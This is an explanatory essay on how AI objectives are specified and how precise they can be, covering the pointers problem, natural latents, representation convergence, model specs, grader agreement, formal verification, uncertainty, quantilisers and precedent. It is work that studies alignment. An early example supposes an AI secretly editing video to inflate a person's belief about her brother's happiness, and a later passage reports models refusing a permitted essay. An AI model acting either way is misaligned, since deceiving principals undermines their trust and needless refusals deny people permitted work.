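This is the average value of *u* that the person's own model predicts if they take action *a*. Most of the variables are latent. People see light and hear sounds, but they mostly care about trees, cars and other people, which they have to infer. They also care about the actual state of these things, even when they will never learn it. For example, someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be happy now.

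To help this person, an AI system with a different model of the world must work out what in its own model, or in the world, corresponds to the variables in *u*. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*, because the person's variables seem to point at real things, which have to be identified.

Take a woman who wants her brother to be happy. She thinks there is an even chance that he is. She also thinks that he smiles on 90 per cent of their video calls when he is happy and on 30 per cent when he is not. If he smiles, she should raise her estimate to

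(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75,

and if he does not smile, she should lower it to 0.125. An AI system can secretly help him find a better job, which raises his chance of being happy to 0.7, or it can secretly edit the video so that he always smiles.

| What the system does | Chance that he is happy | Her average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Helps him find a job | 0.70 | 0.575 |
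| Edits the video | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A system that maximises her estimate of his happiness will edit the video, while one that maximises his happiness itself will help him find a job. The second system needs to identify what "his happiness" refers to in its own model.

The system could describe its plans and ask her to choose, and she would reject the edited video at once. This works well for simple plans, but according to *The Pointers Problem*, she must be able to foresee the effects of each plan, her model must be accurate enough to predict them, and the plan must fit into her model at all. Few people in 1800 could have judged a plan that involved genetic engineering, because they had no concept of a gene.

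The system could instead try to learn her values from her behaviour, but her behaviour gives no information about some of them. Suppose she values her brother's happiness plus *c* times the happiness of a stranger on whom her actions have no effect. The second term adds the same amount to every option, so she makes the same choices whether *c* is 1, 0 or −1, and no amount of observing her would show whether she wishes the stranger well.

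Her model may also be wrong. If she wants the ghost of her grandmother to be happy, there is probably nothing in the world for the system to improve. The happiness of living people could pose a related but less extreme problem. If satisfaction, good feelings and bad feelings vary separately, a good model of her brother may contain all three but no single variable that matches what she calls happiness. The system would have to decide how to weight them, which she has never done herself.

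The system cannot avoid this by adopting her model, because it would then repeat her mistakes about what causes what. If it uses a better model, that model may not define "happiness". The problem does not depend on her being perfectly rational, and it is harder with real people, whose values may not fit any function *u*. Language models seem to use the word "happy" much as people do, so a system may well contain something close to her concept. Wentworth asks when we can be sure that it does.

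### Concepts that any good model would contain

Wentworth thinks some latent variables point to something real. The word "tree" picks out a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice this. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the hope that the world has such patterns at many levels and that most capable learners will settle on concepts for them.

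Some everyday evidence supports this. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. If a baby had to choose among all possible meanings, a few examples would not be nearly enough, so babies must have narrowed down the candidates before they hear the word. But human brains are also very similar to one another, which would explain just as well why babies and adults agree on what words mean.

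Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions under which one learner can guarantee that its concept has a counterpart in another's model. They divide part of the world into two pieces, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent variable *Λ* is *natural* over those pieces if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know *Λ*, learning about *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out *Λ* from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

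Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Once argon in such a container has settled, its atoms move so chaotically that the exact speeds in one small region give no information about the speeds in another some distance away, except through the temperature the two regions share. So temperature satisfies mediation. It also very nearly satisfies redundancy, because each region contains so many atoms. If we calculate the temperature from the average energy of *N* atoms, the typical relative error is √(2/(3*N*)). A cubic millimetre of argon at room temperature and ordinary pressure contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ atoms, so the error is about 5 parts in a billion, or less than two millionths of a degree.

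Most other variables fail one of the conditions. "Whether the gas is above 20 °C" can nearly always be recovered from either region, but it leaves out information that the regions share. If we know only that the gas is above 20 °C, a reading of 80 °C in one region would still help us predict the temperature in the other. "The temperature, plus the speed of one particular atom on the left" satisfies mediation, but nobody can recover that atom's speed from the region on the right.

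The main theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines every variable satisfying redundancy. The mediating variable must contain all the information the two regions share, and the redundant variable contains only shared information. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, each have a latent variable that fully explains the connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and they make the same predictions about the two. If Alice's variable is natural, Bob's must contain all the information in it, however strange his model is. Alice's temperature variable is then a function of whatever variable Bob uses. If Bob's variable is natural too, each variable determines the other.

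The conditions are also necessary. Bob might use the complete state of the left-hand region as his latent variable, since that trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure that Bob could work out her variable only if it can be recovered from the left-hand region alone. He might have chosen the right-hand region instead, so her variable must also be recoverable from that region alone.

The theorem allows for small errors in its conditions, which matters because almost no interesting variable meets them exactly. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of tossing a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, noting whether heads or tails was more common, then doing the same again. The two results usually agree. After seeing the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first result is about 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single toss of a fair coin. The theorem then guarantees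 that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

This is a precise answer to part of the pointers problem, but it assumes more than an AI developer usually knows. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the two pieces, but a very capable system will often predict better than people do. A natural latent also may not exist for the pieces people care about. When one does, the theorem shows that Bob has the information, but not that anybody can find or read it. Bob's variable might be a list of every atom's speed, in a code that Alice doesn't know. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the learners would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. They expect many learners to represent natural latents explicitly, because these are the most compact variables that carry the shared information. They offer this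 as an intuition, and experiments on trained networks are the obvious way to test it.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which says that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh's team tested this by checking whether inputs with similar representations in one network also had similar representations in another.

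For example, one measure uses 1,000 photographs with captions. Each photograph has ten nearest neighbours in an image network, and its caption has ten nearest neighbours in a language network. The measure counts how many of those ten captions belong to the ten neighbouring photographs. By chance, the overlap would average 10/999, or about 1 per cent. Global measures instead compare the whole arrangement of all 1,000 items.

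Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. On many global measures, two unrelated networks get a chance score roughly proportional to *d*/*n*, where *d* is how many numbers a network uses to represent each input and *n* is the number of inputs. Larger networks use more numbers per input, so they score as more alike even if they have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

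To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairs, so that photographs no longer went with their own captions, and recalculated the scores each time. A real score counts only to the extent that it exceeds the usual shuffled score, and if researchers pick the best layer, they must pick it again after each shuffle. After this correction, the trend towards global convergence largely disappeared. Image and text networks still matched significantly in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

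*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the conclusion that only neighbourhoods converge. After calibration, it still finds agreement in the relations among inputs across the whole arrangement, and this agreement generally increases with the networks' capacity. It finds much less convergence when the measure requires the distances to match. Both studies therefore support some shared structure between vision and language, but neither finds that the networks learn the same representation. For example, two networks may both place cats near dogs but differ in how far they place either from foxes. The shared structure is encouraging for recognising typical cats, but it may help less with deciding whether a borderline case is a cat.

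The evidence from language models is more discouraging. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with between 1.5 and 72 billion adjustable weights. The models resembled each other mainly in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer, and they were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were more similar to each other than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612. The paper takes this to mean that learning makes representations diverge, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared designs and shared data.

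The untrained models show that a high similarity score need not reflect any learned concept. Two untrained networks can resemble each other because each mostly passes on the structure of its input in scrambled form. The untrained models are weaker evidence that trained models share no concepts, since two trained networks may both have learned "cat" and still get a lower score because they differ in many other ways.

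*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar patterns of activity do not establish what the patterns represent, so even a perfect score would leave that question open. If every cat in a test activates the same pattern in two networks, the pattern could still mean "cat" in one and "cat, or fox in poor light" in the other. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The paper suggests looking at how a network uses its representations in a task. That seems sensible, since it matters for an objective how the system acts when it encounters a fox in poor light.

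It is also unclear why networks should converge. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two of the proposed reasons. Training may favour simple representations, or fewer representations may work for many tasks than for one. Both reasons would apply to people as well as machines, so the hypothesis also predicts, as *The Platonic Brain* (2026) notes, that better networks will grow more like the human brain. This prediction matters more to anyone who wants machines to share human concepts, because two networks can have similar representations that both differ from ours.

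### From "cat" to "happiness"

Most of these experiments concern what is in a picture or a sentence, so a network could do well on them and still have unusual concepts for the things people care about most. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from the University of Chicago, argues that a system that has learned to pick out dogs or tables as people do is unlikely to switch to stranger concepts, because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog. It considers theoretical concepts more likely to differ, since physicists have replaced the ancient Greeks' ideas about matter while people have kept the concept "dog". The essay also describes concepts that people invent for a purpose, such as "pawn" in chess, which nobody would think of without the game.

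The essay does not discuss happiness, and it offers arguments rather than experiments. But "happiness" seems to share something with all three groups. People see it in faces, psychologists have theories about it, and doctors and governments define it for their own purposes. A very capable system might split it into separate concepts, as physicists did with "hotness".

If "wildcat" were a natural latent over an animal's coat and genome, either one would be enough to determine the label. Among the 130 Scottish cats with both scores, the uncertainty about the genetic label is 0.98 bits before looking at the coat. Knowing whether the cat passed the coat test reduces this only to 0.61 bits, and the remaining uncertainty is about ten times the figure for the coin. The full coat score would probably reduce it somewhat more than a pass or fail does. In Germany, where hybrids are rare, "wildcat" should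 be much closer to a natural latent.

Happiness looks more like the Scottish case. Nobody could tell from the suffering artist's phone reports that she would put herself on step 9 of the ladder. Satisfaction might still be nearly natural over her answers to several questions about her life, and mood might be nearly natural over her reports on a single day. Each would then be a reasonable candidate for a concept that people and machines share, but the theorem doesn't imply that a weighted average of the two would also be one.

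"Good" raises a further difficulty, which Arbital illustrates with chimpanzees. People are used to caring about whole human minds. A chimpanzee has some of the same abilities, such as planning and empathy, but lacks others, such as language with human-like grammar. Even if we knew every relevant fact about its brain, we would still have to decide how much to care about it. A system that redefined "person" in terms of parts of the brain would be making that decision for us.

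Representing what people call good is useful to a learner that only needs to predict the world, because it helps predict what people will say and do. Where nearly everyone agrees, that concept may be close to natural, since it could be learned from any large group of people. Where people disagree, as they do about chimpanzees, the learner can predict both sides very well by representing each side's opinion accurately, and adopting either opinion would not improve its predictions.

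## How are the objectives of AI systems specified in practice, and how precisely?

Where people disagree about what is good, the developers of an AI system have to decide which side it should take. They mostly do this by describing what they want in ordinary English. People or other AI models then judge whether particular answers fit the description. The level of agreement among these judges is a rough guide to how precise the objective is, much as the agreement between the coat score and the genetic test was for "wildcat".

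### Principles written in English

OpenAI describes the intended behaviour of its models in a document called the Model Spec. Anthropic does the same for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution*, which it calls "the final authority on our vision for Claude". Anthropic says that all other guidance and training should be consistent with the constitution, but that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

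The first version of Claude's constitution, from 2023, consisted of instructions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), Anthropic replaced it partly because Claude struggled to apply the instructions to situations they did not mention. The January 2026 version explains the reasons behind each principle, in the hope that Claude will generalise from them. It also keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

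Such a document affects a model mainly through training. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) explains that Anthropic uses the constitution to generate example conversations and rank alternative responses, then updates the model with this data. The model therefore learns a principle such as "be honest" from many examples and many judgments that one response is better than another. If the principle is vague, the person or system making those judgments has to interpret it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) similarly argues that principles that conflict or leave gaps give annotators and training algorithms a lot of discretion.

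Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflicted. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats. Twelve leading models answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. Of some 300,000 varied requests, more than 220,000 produced a significant difference between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced significant differences among most of them.

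Different companies want different things from their models, so some of that disagreement was intentional. A better test of a document is whether models trained on it agree. Zhang and colleagues had three graders (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) compare answers from five OpenAI models with the full Model Spec. By majority vote of the graders, all five models passed on 76 per cent of randomly chosen requests, but on only 18 per cent of requests where the models disagreed strongly. All five failed on 1 per cent of the random requests and 5 per cent of those with strong disagreement.

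If five models answer a request in quite different ways and all break the rules, perhaps no answer could have followed them. Zhang and colleagues found examples of this. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions and also avoid helping with dangerous things, so when a request could come from either a researcher or a criminal, answering breaks one principle and refusing breaks the other. But models can also fail in the same way because of their training. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec says that no topic is off limits. OpenAI's principles about accuracy give a reason to refuse, so it is not obvious whether the document or the models are at fault.

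The graders disagreed with each other too. Across 5,000 answers, each pair of graders gave the same verdict 68 to 77 per cent of the time, or 72 per cent on average. This is less impressive than it sounds. The graders flagged about 40 per cent of the answers as problematic, so two graders who flagged that many at random would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 per cent of them. A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this:

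*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here it is (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Most of these disagreements came from different readings of the principles, not from oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and a model supplied one. The grader o3 rated this acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet counted the omission itself as a failure of accuracy. Both readings seem defensible, and more careful grading would not show which is right.

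The failure rate also depends on how many graders must object. On the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five failed 9.7 per cent of the time if a majority of graders had to object, and 49.4 per cent of the time if one objection was enough. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult, so these figures don't describe ordinary conversations, and the models are from 2025. Still, the figures show how much of an objective can remain undecided after a company publishes a long, detailed description of it.

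### Rubrics and the doctors who wrote them

Developers can reduce the room for interpretation by breaking "a good answer" into smaller questions. OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark for medical advice, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own *rubric*, a list of criteria written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The score is the total points divided by the maximum possible. Developers can use such a score to test a model or as a reward in training.

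The criteria look much more precise than "be helpful", but physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets them. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on criteria that apply across many conversations. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases. Because physicians said "met" 77 per cent of the time, they would have agreed on about 65 per cent of cases by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is just under 0.4. Borgohain and Mariathas also report HealthBench's own figures for agreement, which range from 55 to 75 per cent both among physicians and between physicians and the grading model.

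Agreement was similar in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, where two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6 per cent of 911 items. This raw agreement was slightly lower than in the original, but kappa was higher, at 0.51, because the verdicts were more evenly divided and so chance agreement was only about 50 per cent.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, while differences between criteria explained 15.8 per cent. The other 81.8 per cent depended on the particular case, and neither medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria explained much of it. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about those in between, much as people disagree about whether some objects count as furniture.

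Some of the disagreement seems avoidable. When a conversation lacked context or contained an ambiguous phrase, the odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was unclear. When the only uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer, the odds were no higher, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should include that caveat. Supplying the missing details should therefore help, as adding "at 20 °C" helped with the rod, but not by much, because this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

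Because physicians are expensive, a language model, GPT-4.1, usually applies the rubrics. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) checked it against 3,000 verdicts by physicians using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, however rare one of them is. The model scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. On 52 cases in *JHealthBench-L*, however, the physicians scored higher, at 0.728, while English-language graders scored at most 0.674.

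Even a model that agrees with physicians more often than they agree with one another may be far from perfect. Suppose each criterion has a right verdict, each physician gives it 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Two physicians would then agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5 per cent of verdicts, while a perfect grader would agree with each of them on 85 per cent. A grader that agreed with each physician on slightly more than 74.5 per cent could still be making nearly as many mistakes as they do. If some criteria have no right verdict, a grader's accuracy on those criteria is undefined.

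Whoever writes a rubric must also decide how much each part counts. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. The summaries earned 54.2 per cent of the available points for accuracy, 21.6 per cent for completeness, and 38.2 per cent over all types of criteria. If the physicians had given more points to accuracy, the same summaries would have scored higher overall. A measure of happiness requires the same kind of decision about how much satisfaction makes up for how much sadness.

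### Language models as judges

The use of language models as judges has spread far beyond medicine because it is cheap and fast. Developers use them to evaluate finished systems, label data and supply rewards during training. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which model judges agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that such comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers have mostly studied the reliability of model judges, meaning whether their verdicts are consistent. The usual evidence for validity is correlation with human verdicts, which helps only if the human verdicts are themselves valid. In research on generated text, human judges have often worked from vague instructions or undefined criteria.

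Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a standard set of summaries with human ratings for qualities such as fluency. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated each from 1 to 5, using a definition of fluency based on grammar and good writing in individual sentences. Later researchers used the same ratings to validate model judges but changed the task. One group replaced the definition with its own and used a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the definition but also tried a scale from 1 to 100, and a third gave no definition. A high correlation with the original ratings would then show that the judge's scores tracked something that also influenced the annotators, but not that it was fluency. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that models often apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in their instructions, and mix up criteria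 such as fluency and relevance.

Many researchers don't report whether their judges agree beyond chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and 26 gave no statistic that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole.

Caban and three language models each coded all 55 papers in the survey. Their agreement was 0.83, on a scale like kappa's, on whether a paper reported any chance-corrected statistic, which is close to a matter of fact. They agreed much less on whether the statistic suited the paper's design, which calls for judgement. Depending on the rater, between 61 and 84 per cent of papers had an unsuitable, incomplete or missing statistic.

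| What the judges had to decide | Judges | Same verdict | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer follows the Model Spec, on difficult requests | Three language models | 68 to 77% | 0.42 |
| Whether an answer meets a HealthBench criterion | Physicians | 77.5% of cases | Just under 0.4 |
| The same, in the Japanese version | Two physicians | 75.6% | 0.51 |
| Whether a paper reports a chance-corrected statistic | One researcher and three language models | Not reported | 0.83 |

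Caban proposes requiring at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 where a score is used to decide whether a company may release a system. None of the first three rows reaches 0.67. But these thresholds are conventions, and they are strict by medical standards. Borgohain and Mariathas note that when psychiatrists tested the official criteria for major depression, kappa was only 0.28. Requiring 0.80 would exclude nearly every open-ended judgement about medical advice, including those made by doctors. It might be wiser to report the disagreement and avoid relying on differences smaller than it.

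### What engineers can state exactly

Engineers can state some objectives far more precisely than those that depend on concepts such as "cat" or "happiness". For example, a rule might require that the water in a heating system never exceeds 80 °C, or that a program never uses more than 2 gigabytes of memory. People may occasionally argue about a reading of 80.01 °C, but not about what the rule means. For a simple program, a mathematical proof can establish that the memory limit holds for every input, whereas tests cover only the inputs tried.

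*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get guarantees of this kind for AI systems. It requires a *safety specification*, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Assuming the world model is right, a *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification or gives a firm upper bound on the probability that it fails to.

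Proving that the system will stay within the memory limit requires only a model of the computer. For the temperature limit, the proof also requires a model of the boiler and pipes, and the guarantee depends on that model being accurate. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, a proof covering *n* steps guarantees success with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is one in a million and the system takes one step a second, the guaranteed probability is about 92 per cent for a day and only 55 per cent for a week. These figures are lower bounds, and the system may well do better.

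Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications on a scale from 0, where there is none, to 7, where the specification covers everything people might want in every context. Principles in English that an AI system interprets, like those in a constitution, are at level 2. Formal rules for a few limited properties, such as a robot never colliding with anything, are at level 3. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but a trained network determines what some of the formula's terms refer to. A proof could then show that a robot never does anything the network classifies as harmful, but not that the network classifies harm correctly.

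They accept that "harm" is very difficult to specify. The word is vague, and in some cases people dispute whether anyone was harmed. Even where people would agree, whether a chatbot's advice does harm depends on a great many facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice that it *believes* to be harmful would avoid the need for such detail, but only if someone could read its beliefs reliably. A simple proxy for harm would be subject to Goodhart's law.

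Young (2025) makes the stronger claim in *What is Harm?* that harm cannot be completely specified. Young treats harm as a fact outside the specification and argues that no system can contain perfect information about something external to it. A specification therefore always leaves some uncertainty about which situations are harmful.

This argument seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to a rule about water above 80 °C. The water's temperature is a fact outside the rule, yet the rule settles which temperatures count. Young only sketches a proof, and assumes in it that whatever is external must include something the specification lacks, which is what the proof needs to show. Young's example from medicine is more persuasive. A doctor who can treat either five people with moderate injuries or one person with severe injuries could minimise either the total harm or the worst harm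 to any individual. Knowing everything about the injuries would not tell the doctor which of these "minimise harm" means.

Supporters of formal methods can reply that preventing some disasters does not require a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computer chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that precise "guardrails" could constrain even an AI system that nobody understands, if it had to supply a proof of safety with each action it recommended. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a short program can check it.

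Whether a machine can be proved to obey a safety rule depends on the rule. A DNA synthesiser that refuses to make any sequence on a fixed list has an exact specification, but a slightly altered sequence could be just as dangerous and missing from the list. The rule "Never make anything that causes a serious disease" would cover the altered sequence, but proving that a machine obeys it would require a complete theory of how DNA affects the body. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of formal rules, and that a proof would also require very accurate data about the starting conditions.

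*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing techniques could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave, but supported further work on those techniques. Better automated provers should make verification less laborious, but they will not make it easier to agree on a specification of "harm". For now, exact limits seem most useful for equipment that an AI system might use, since an engineer can describe a chip or a lock much more completely than they can describe a person.

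### Keeping the system uncertain

Developers who cannot state an objective exactly can give the system a range of possible objectives and have it treat people's behaviour as evidence about which is right. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a version called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a person and a machine share a goal but only the person knows what it is. The machine then has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

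Suppose someone asks a household robot to tidy a study, and the robot finds a pile of old papers. It estimates a 90 per cent chance that its owner would be glad to lose them, a benefit of 10, and a 10 per cent chance that they are precious, a loss of 40. If it throws them away, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5.

If the system asks first, it will throw them away only when the owner agrees. The interruption subtracts 1, so the expected value of asking is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and the system therefore asks.

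If the robot instead puts the chance that the papers are precious at only 1 per cent, throwing them away is worth 9.5 and asking is worth 8.9, so it throws them away without asking. In general, it asks when the probability of a mistake times the resulting loss exceeds the value lost by asking. This protection depends on the robot's probabilities, so if the papers are precious but the robot gives this too low a probability, it will destroy them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that methods for learning what people want are very sensitive to assumptions about how people behave, and that even unlimited data often fits more than one set of preferences.

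Asking also works only if the person can answer. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants, as a very intelligent AI might serve us. A fungus is killing the ants, which cannot understand what a disease is. If the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can steer infected ants away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies die. In another version, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. A council eventually decides, amid controversy, that the ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

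Uncertainty may still be useful for present systems, whose owners can usually understand the options. But the story suggests that the approach has greater drawbacks as a system becomes more capable, because the system must either give up benefits that people cannot evaluate or guess what they would say about things they have never thought about.

### Limiting how hard it optimises

Another approach is to pursue the imprecise objective less aggressively. An exact limit has this effect, because a heating system that already keeps the water below 80 °C does not meet its objective any better by cooling the water further. For objectives that the system should maximise, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a rule called a *quantiliser*. It ranks actions from a fairly safe source, such as those a competent person might take, by the objective. It then picks at random from the top fraction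 *q* instead of taking the highest-scoring action.

This limits the damage from mistakes in the objective. If the original source takes action *a* with probability *p*(*a*), the quantiliser takes it with probability *p*(*a*)/*q* if it is in the top fraction and zero otherwise. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely. So if actions from the original source have an average cost of *c*, by any measure of cost that is never negative, the quantiliser's average cost is at most

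*c*/*q*.

The designers do not need to know what the harm is. With *q* = 0.01, a disaster that the original source causes once in a million actions happens at most once in 10,000, even if the objective wrongly gives it the highest score. A system that always took the top-scoring action would then cause the disaster every time the option was available. The rule also allows a wrongly rewarded answer to become at most 100 times more likely, whereas under the KL penalty a trained model could make it a billion times more likely with almost no penalty.

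The rule gives up some quality. With the earlier reward model, which had a reliability of 0.7 and bell-curve errors, the best-scoring of 1,000 answers had an expected quality of 2.71, while a random choice from the top 1 per cent averages about 2.23. The bound also weakens as *q* gets smaller. To find something that a competent person would do only once in a million attempts, *q* must be about a millionth, and the bound for the one-in-a-million disaster is then 1, which gives no protection. The bound applies to each decision separately, so a system that makes 10,000 decisions could reach one expected disaster even with *q* = 0.01. The protection also depends on the original source being fairly safe, and people's everyday actions may not be a safe guide for a machine that can copy itself or act thousands of times faster.

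### Deciding by precedent

Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that AI developers face much the same problem as judges, who must apply general language to situations its drafters did not foresee. The law has long had to work with terms that nobody can define exactly. For example, someone who leaves a shop floor wet may be liable for negligence if they failed to take reasonable care, but no statute lists everything that counts as reasonable. Courts compare each new accident with earlier ones, and the decision becomes a precedent for later cases.

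*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested this method on two tasks: deciding which comments to remove from three Reddit communities, and rating how toxic social media posts were for two groups of people. In one condition, participants saw the written rules. In the other, they saw the 15 most similar past cases and marked which applied, and the outcomes of the marked cases determined the decision. In four of the five groups, using past cases matched the group's own decisions significantly more often than using rules, by 16 to 23 percentage points. When language models made the decisions, the gain was 21 to 33 points in the same four groups. The fifth group, a community that judges personal disputes and is lenient about what people post, showed no significant gain.

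The precedents had to be binding to be more accurate than the rules. Participants also gave their own verdicts after reading the past cases, and in those four groups these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than following the rules. This suggests that people were better at recognising which cases were alike than at reaching the group's decision themselves. The study had only 95 participants, and "accurate" means matching the group's decision, which may have been unwise.

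Binding precedents preserve bad decisions along with good ones. They also require decided cases, which a developer won't have for something new. Relevant cases are also hard to find, because the embeddings Chen and Zhang used to find them can match two comments just because they share a topic.

Precedents do not fully determine the next decision, just as Yudkowsky's labelled smiles did not determine a concept. Caputo says that when several rules fit the past cases, judges choose among them by considering things such as justice and policy, and give reasons that later judges can use. Judges who weigh those considerations differently may still reach different decisions, but each decision settles one more case, and people who object to it can see what was decided and argue for changing it.
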